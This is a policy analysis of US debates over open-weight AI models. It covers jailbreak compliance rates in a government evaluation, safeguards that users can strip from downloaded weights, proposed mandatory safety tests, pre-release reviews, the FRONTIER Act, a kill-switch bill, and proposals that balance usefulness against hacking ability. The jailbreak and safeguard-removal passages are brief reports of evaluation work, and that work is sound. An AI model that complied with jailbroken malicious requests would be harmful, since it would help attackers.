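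The Manhattan Institute lists more specific dangers. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws if the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. But no public evidence shows that the Chinese state has planted a hidden weakness in any model. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's tests, so these problems don't follow from openness itself.

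Uren finds the House report vague about security, since any AI system could have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, already treats all its models' output as untrusted. Uren is more worried that American labs will fail to offer a competitive alternative, which restrictions on Chinese models alone would not fix.

### Weights that nobody can recall

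Both sides agree that a developer loses control of published weights. The letter's signatories accept this as a real and distinct risk but reject prohibition as the remedy. The Wilson Center adds that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers. This marginal-risk argument holds only while the foreign models are as capable as the American one under review, so it would not justify publishing the first open model that can do something new and dangerous.

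Some people also consider safety tests of open models pointless, because users can remove the safeguards. Tech Policy Press published a reply arguing that whatever justifies federal supervision of closed models also justifies it for open ones. The objection about removable safeguards is sound against tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but not against tests of the model with its refusals removed.

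### Anthropic's position and its critics

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones using them for crime. He instead supported keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

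The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend), and less capable models would be exempt. Amodei wanted to use the results to determine whether open models are riskier. He also thought the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

His statement leaves open the hardest parts of the criterion: the level at which a model becomes "sufficiently capable", the pass mark, who does the testing and what happens if a model fails. A single pass mark for open and closed models would also be hard to set. If testers leave a closed model's filters on, the results reflect protection that users of an open model won't have. If they turn the filters off for both, a closed model could fail even though its developer can control access to it.

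Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business from cheaper competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that keep rivals out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied the charge. The charge has some merit, because tougher action on chips and distillation would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a safety test is a smaller obstacle for a closed developer, which can respond to a bad result by adding filters. But the simplest way to protect Anthropic would have been a ban on Chinese models, which Amodei rejected. The Decoder also notes that he had warned about his own company's models, and that those warnings helped cause an American ban.

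Just Security also criticised Amodei's position, reading it as an attempt to target Chinese models and spare the rest. That describes the measures on chips and distillation fairly well, but his proposed tests would apply to models from any country. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found his concerns about cybersecurity credible but worried that limits on access would favour large AI companies. It wanted regulators to consider capability and enforceable controls, not just openness.

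An opinion article in the Washington Examiner opposes both requiring federal permission to publish weights and holding developers indefinitely liable for what strangers build with them. It proposes that the government require transparency about serious incidents and fund security research. Under that approach, the developer would still make the final decision about release.

### The White House tests leave out open models

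The Trump administration's framework for testing AI models before release reportedly exempts American open-weight models, although open weights are usually the greater worry. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release, and on 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for these examinations. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American media, reports that developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. The government might include American open-weight models later if they became much more capable.

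The government would therefore test models that their developers can still withdraw and exempt open models, which can't be withdrawn. The exemption would do little harm if all the exempt models are far behind the best models at hacking. But the framework is not public, and the companies and the White House may disagree about what counts as state of the art, so outsiders can't tell how strong an open model would have to be to lose the exemption.

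### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the day before the letter. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same line as in California's law, but it sorts them by spending as well as revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

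| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also pay a licensed verifier to assess whether the precautions are adequate |

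The developer would still choose its own capability thresholds, but these would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with more risk than a less useful one.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" and has no separate rule for open weights. A company that had hosted a model for months would therefore have to publish a new report if it then released the weights and the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It could publish that report on the day of the release, leaving outsiders no time to object.

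Two clauses in the bill could conflict over whether help already available from an AI model counts as public. The first treats help with a weapon as catastrophic only if that help "is not publicly available". A later clause, like the one in California's law, excludes public information only if it comes from a source other than an AI model. If a new model gave the same dangerous help as GLM-5.3, the developer could cite the first clause and argue that the help is already public, while the government could cite the second and reply that help from another model doesn't count.

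Commerce could stop a release by emergency order if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. To stop an open-weight release, the order would have to come before publication. Only the very large developers would have a verifier with continuous access, and the verifier would have up to 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to Commerce. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent, which would be particularly valuable for open weights.

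Two other proposals would give the government more direct power. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. No developer can shut down copies that others have downloaded. But the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that gives its model away could easily fall below the revenue threshold.

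### A bargain with a floor and a ceiling

Most of these proposals limit what developers may publish. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggested in October 2026 that the government should also get them to publish more. Leading labs want to cooperate against theft and distillation, for instance by sharing information about suspicious customers, but they are cautious because regulators could see an agreement among rivals as collusion under competition law. The labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects them if they stay within set limits.

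Under the proposal, a lab that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would need to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, without threatening the labs' intellectual property. The institute believes that models meeting all these conditions exist but that the range of acceptable capability is narrow.

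The floor concerns a model's usefulness and the ceiling its danger, so the gap between them can't be measured on one scale. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 50 for general ability and 60 for hacking. The evaluators could set a fixed hacking ceiling of 50, or a relative one of 60, reasoning that attackers can already download a model that good at hacking.

| American model | General ability | Hacking | Floor: above 50 | Fixed ceiling: below 50 | Relative ceiling: 60 or below |
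|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 35 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| B | 55 | 45 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| C | 55 | 58 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| D | 65 | 75 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

With a fixed ceiling, the bargain depends on whether a lab can build Model B. It plausibly can if the dangerous skill is in biology, but hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming, so a lab that tries to build a good open coding model is likely to end up with Model C.

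A relative ceiling would let it publish C. But Chinese developers would then set both limits for American ones, because each stronger Chinese release would raise how useful an American model has to be and how dangerous it is allowed to be.

Muse Spark Open is the closest example to a real test. According to Meta, it met the company's safety thresholds, which are a rough ceiling, but it trailed Kimi K3 in coding. It would therefore have missed the floor for programmers, though perhaps not for other customers.

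There is more room in general ability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports late-November scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. An American lab could release a model that scores 15 points below Fable 5.2 and still be ahead. In August the best American and Chinese models were only three points apart on this index, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its method, so part of the increase may come from the new tests.

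### How often labs would have to publish

A lab will want to sell a model for some time before giving it away. It will also worry about distillation, because anyone with the weights can generate unlimited answers to train another model on, and the lab can't stop them by closing an account. Both concerns give labs a reason to publish older models, which makes the floor harder to meet.

Suppose an American lab publishes each model six months after launch, and the best Chinese open models are nine months behind the frontier, the highest estimate in Tom's Hardware. The American model would be three months ahead of the Chinese ones when released. If Chinese developers kept pace, they would catch up three months later, so the lab would have to publish four times a year to stay ahead. With one release a year, it would be behind for nine months out of twelve. If the Chinese models were only four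 months behind, as the British AI Security Institute found for short hacking exercises, the American model would already be behind when it came out.

Price makes the floor a little easier to reach. The institute attributes the success of Chinese models largely to their low price, which results from many companies competing to host the same weights. Companies would compete to host American weights too. An American model that only matches the Chinese ones might then win customers who prefer an American supplier, provided it takes no more computing to run.

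The bargain also gives some labs an incentive to fail the risk evaluation. A lab that wants the safe harbour's legal protection but not the competition could keep its models closed if they failed. The agreement could prevent this by requiring such a lab to publish the strongest version that passes, or lose the protection.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) avoids that problem by offering money. The government would set performance and safety criteria in advance and pay developers that deliver an open model meeting both, so labs would want to pass. Hedlin thinks the fund would need tens of billions of dollars. He also suggests that closed labs sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models, which would turn the labs' main fear about distillation into a source of income. Under his plan the government sets both the performance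 and safety criteria, whereas the Manhattan Institute gives the safety decision to independent evaluators. Neither plan can succeed with a fixed limit on hacking ability unless someone finds a way to build a model that is good at programming without also being good at hacking.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December the government had banned neither Chinese nor American open-weight models. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese lab to the Entity List over the distillation charges. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions in July, but Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials had taken no punitive action. They were discussing a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear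 whether the plan had much support.

The FRONTIER Act fell behind its sponsors' timetable. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, which the original would have overridden. The full text had still not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

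| Proposal | Who would decide whether a model qualifies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House testing | The government tests closed models that developers submit | Voluntary; American open models exempt when announced |
| Anthropic's mandatory tests | Not specified | A company's proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, under federal minimum rules; licensed verifiers check the largest | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
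| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown | In committee; Lieu wants a vote before January |
| Manhattan Institute's bargain | Independent evaluators | A think tank's proposal |
| Hedlin's advance payments | The government | One author's proposal |

A chip rule is the measure most likely to change which weights people can download. Commerce's restrictions on renting advanced computing abroad to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, and some data centres that already serve them need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA cites a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Fewer strong Chinese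 releases would lower the floor in the Manhattan Institute's bargain and make it easier for American labs to publish a useful model under a fixed ceiling. They would also weaken the labs' argument that attackers can already download something just as good.
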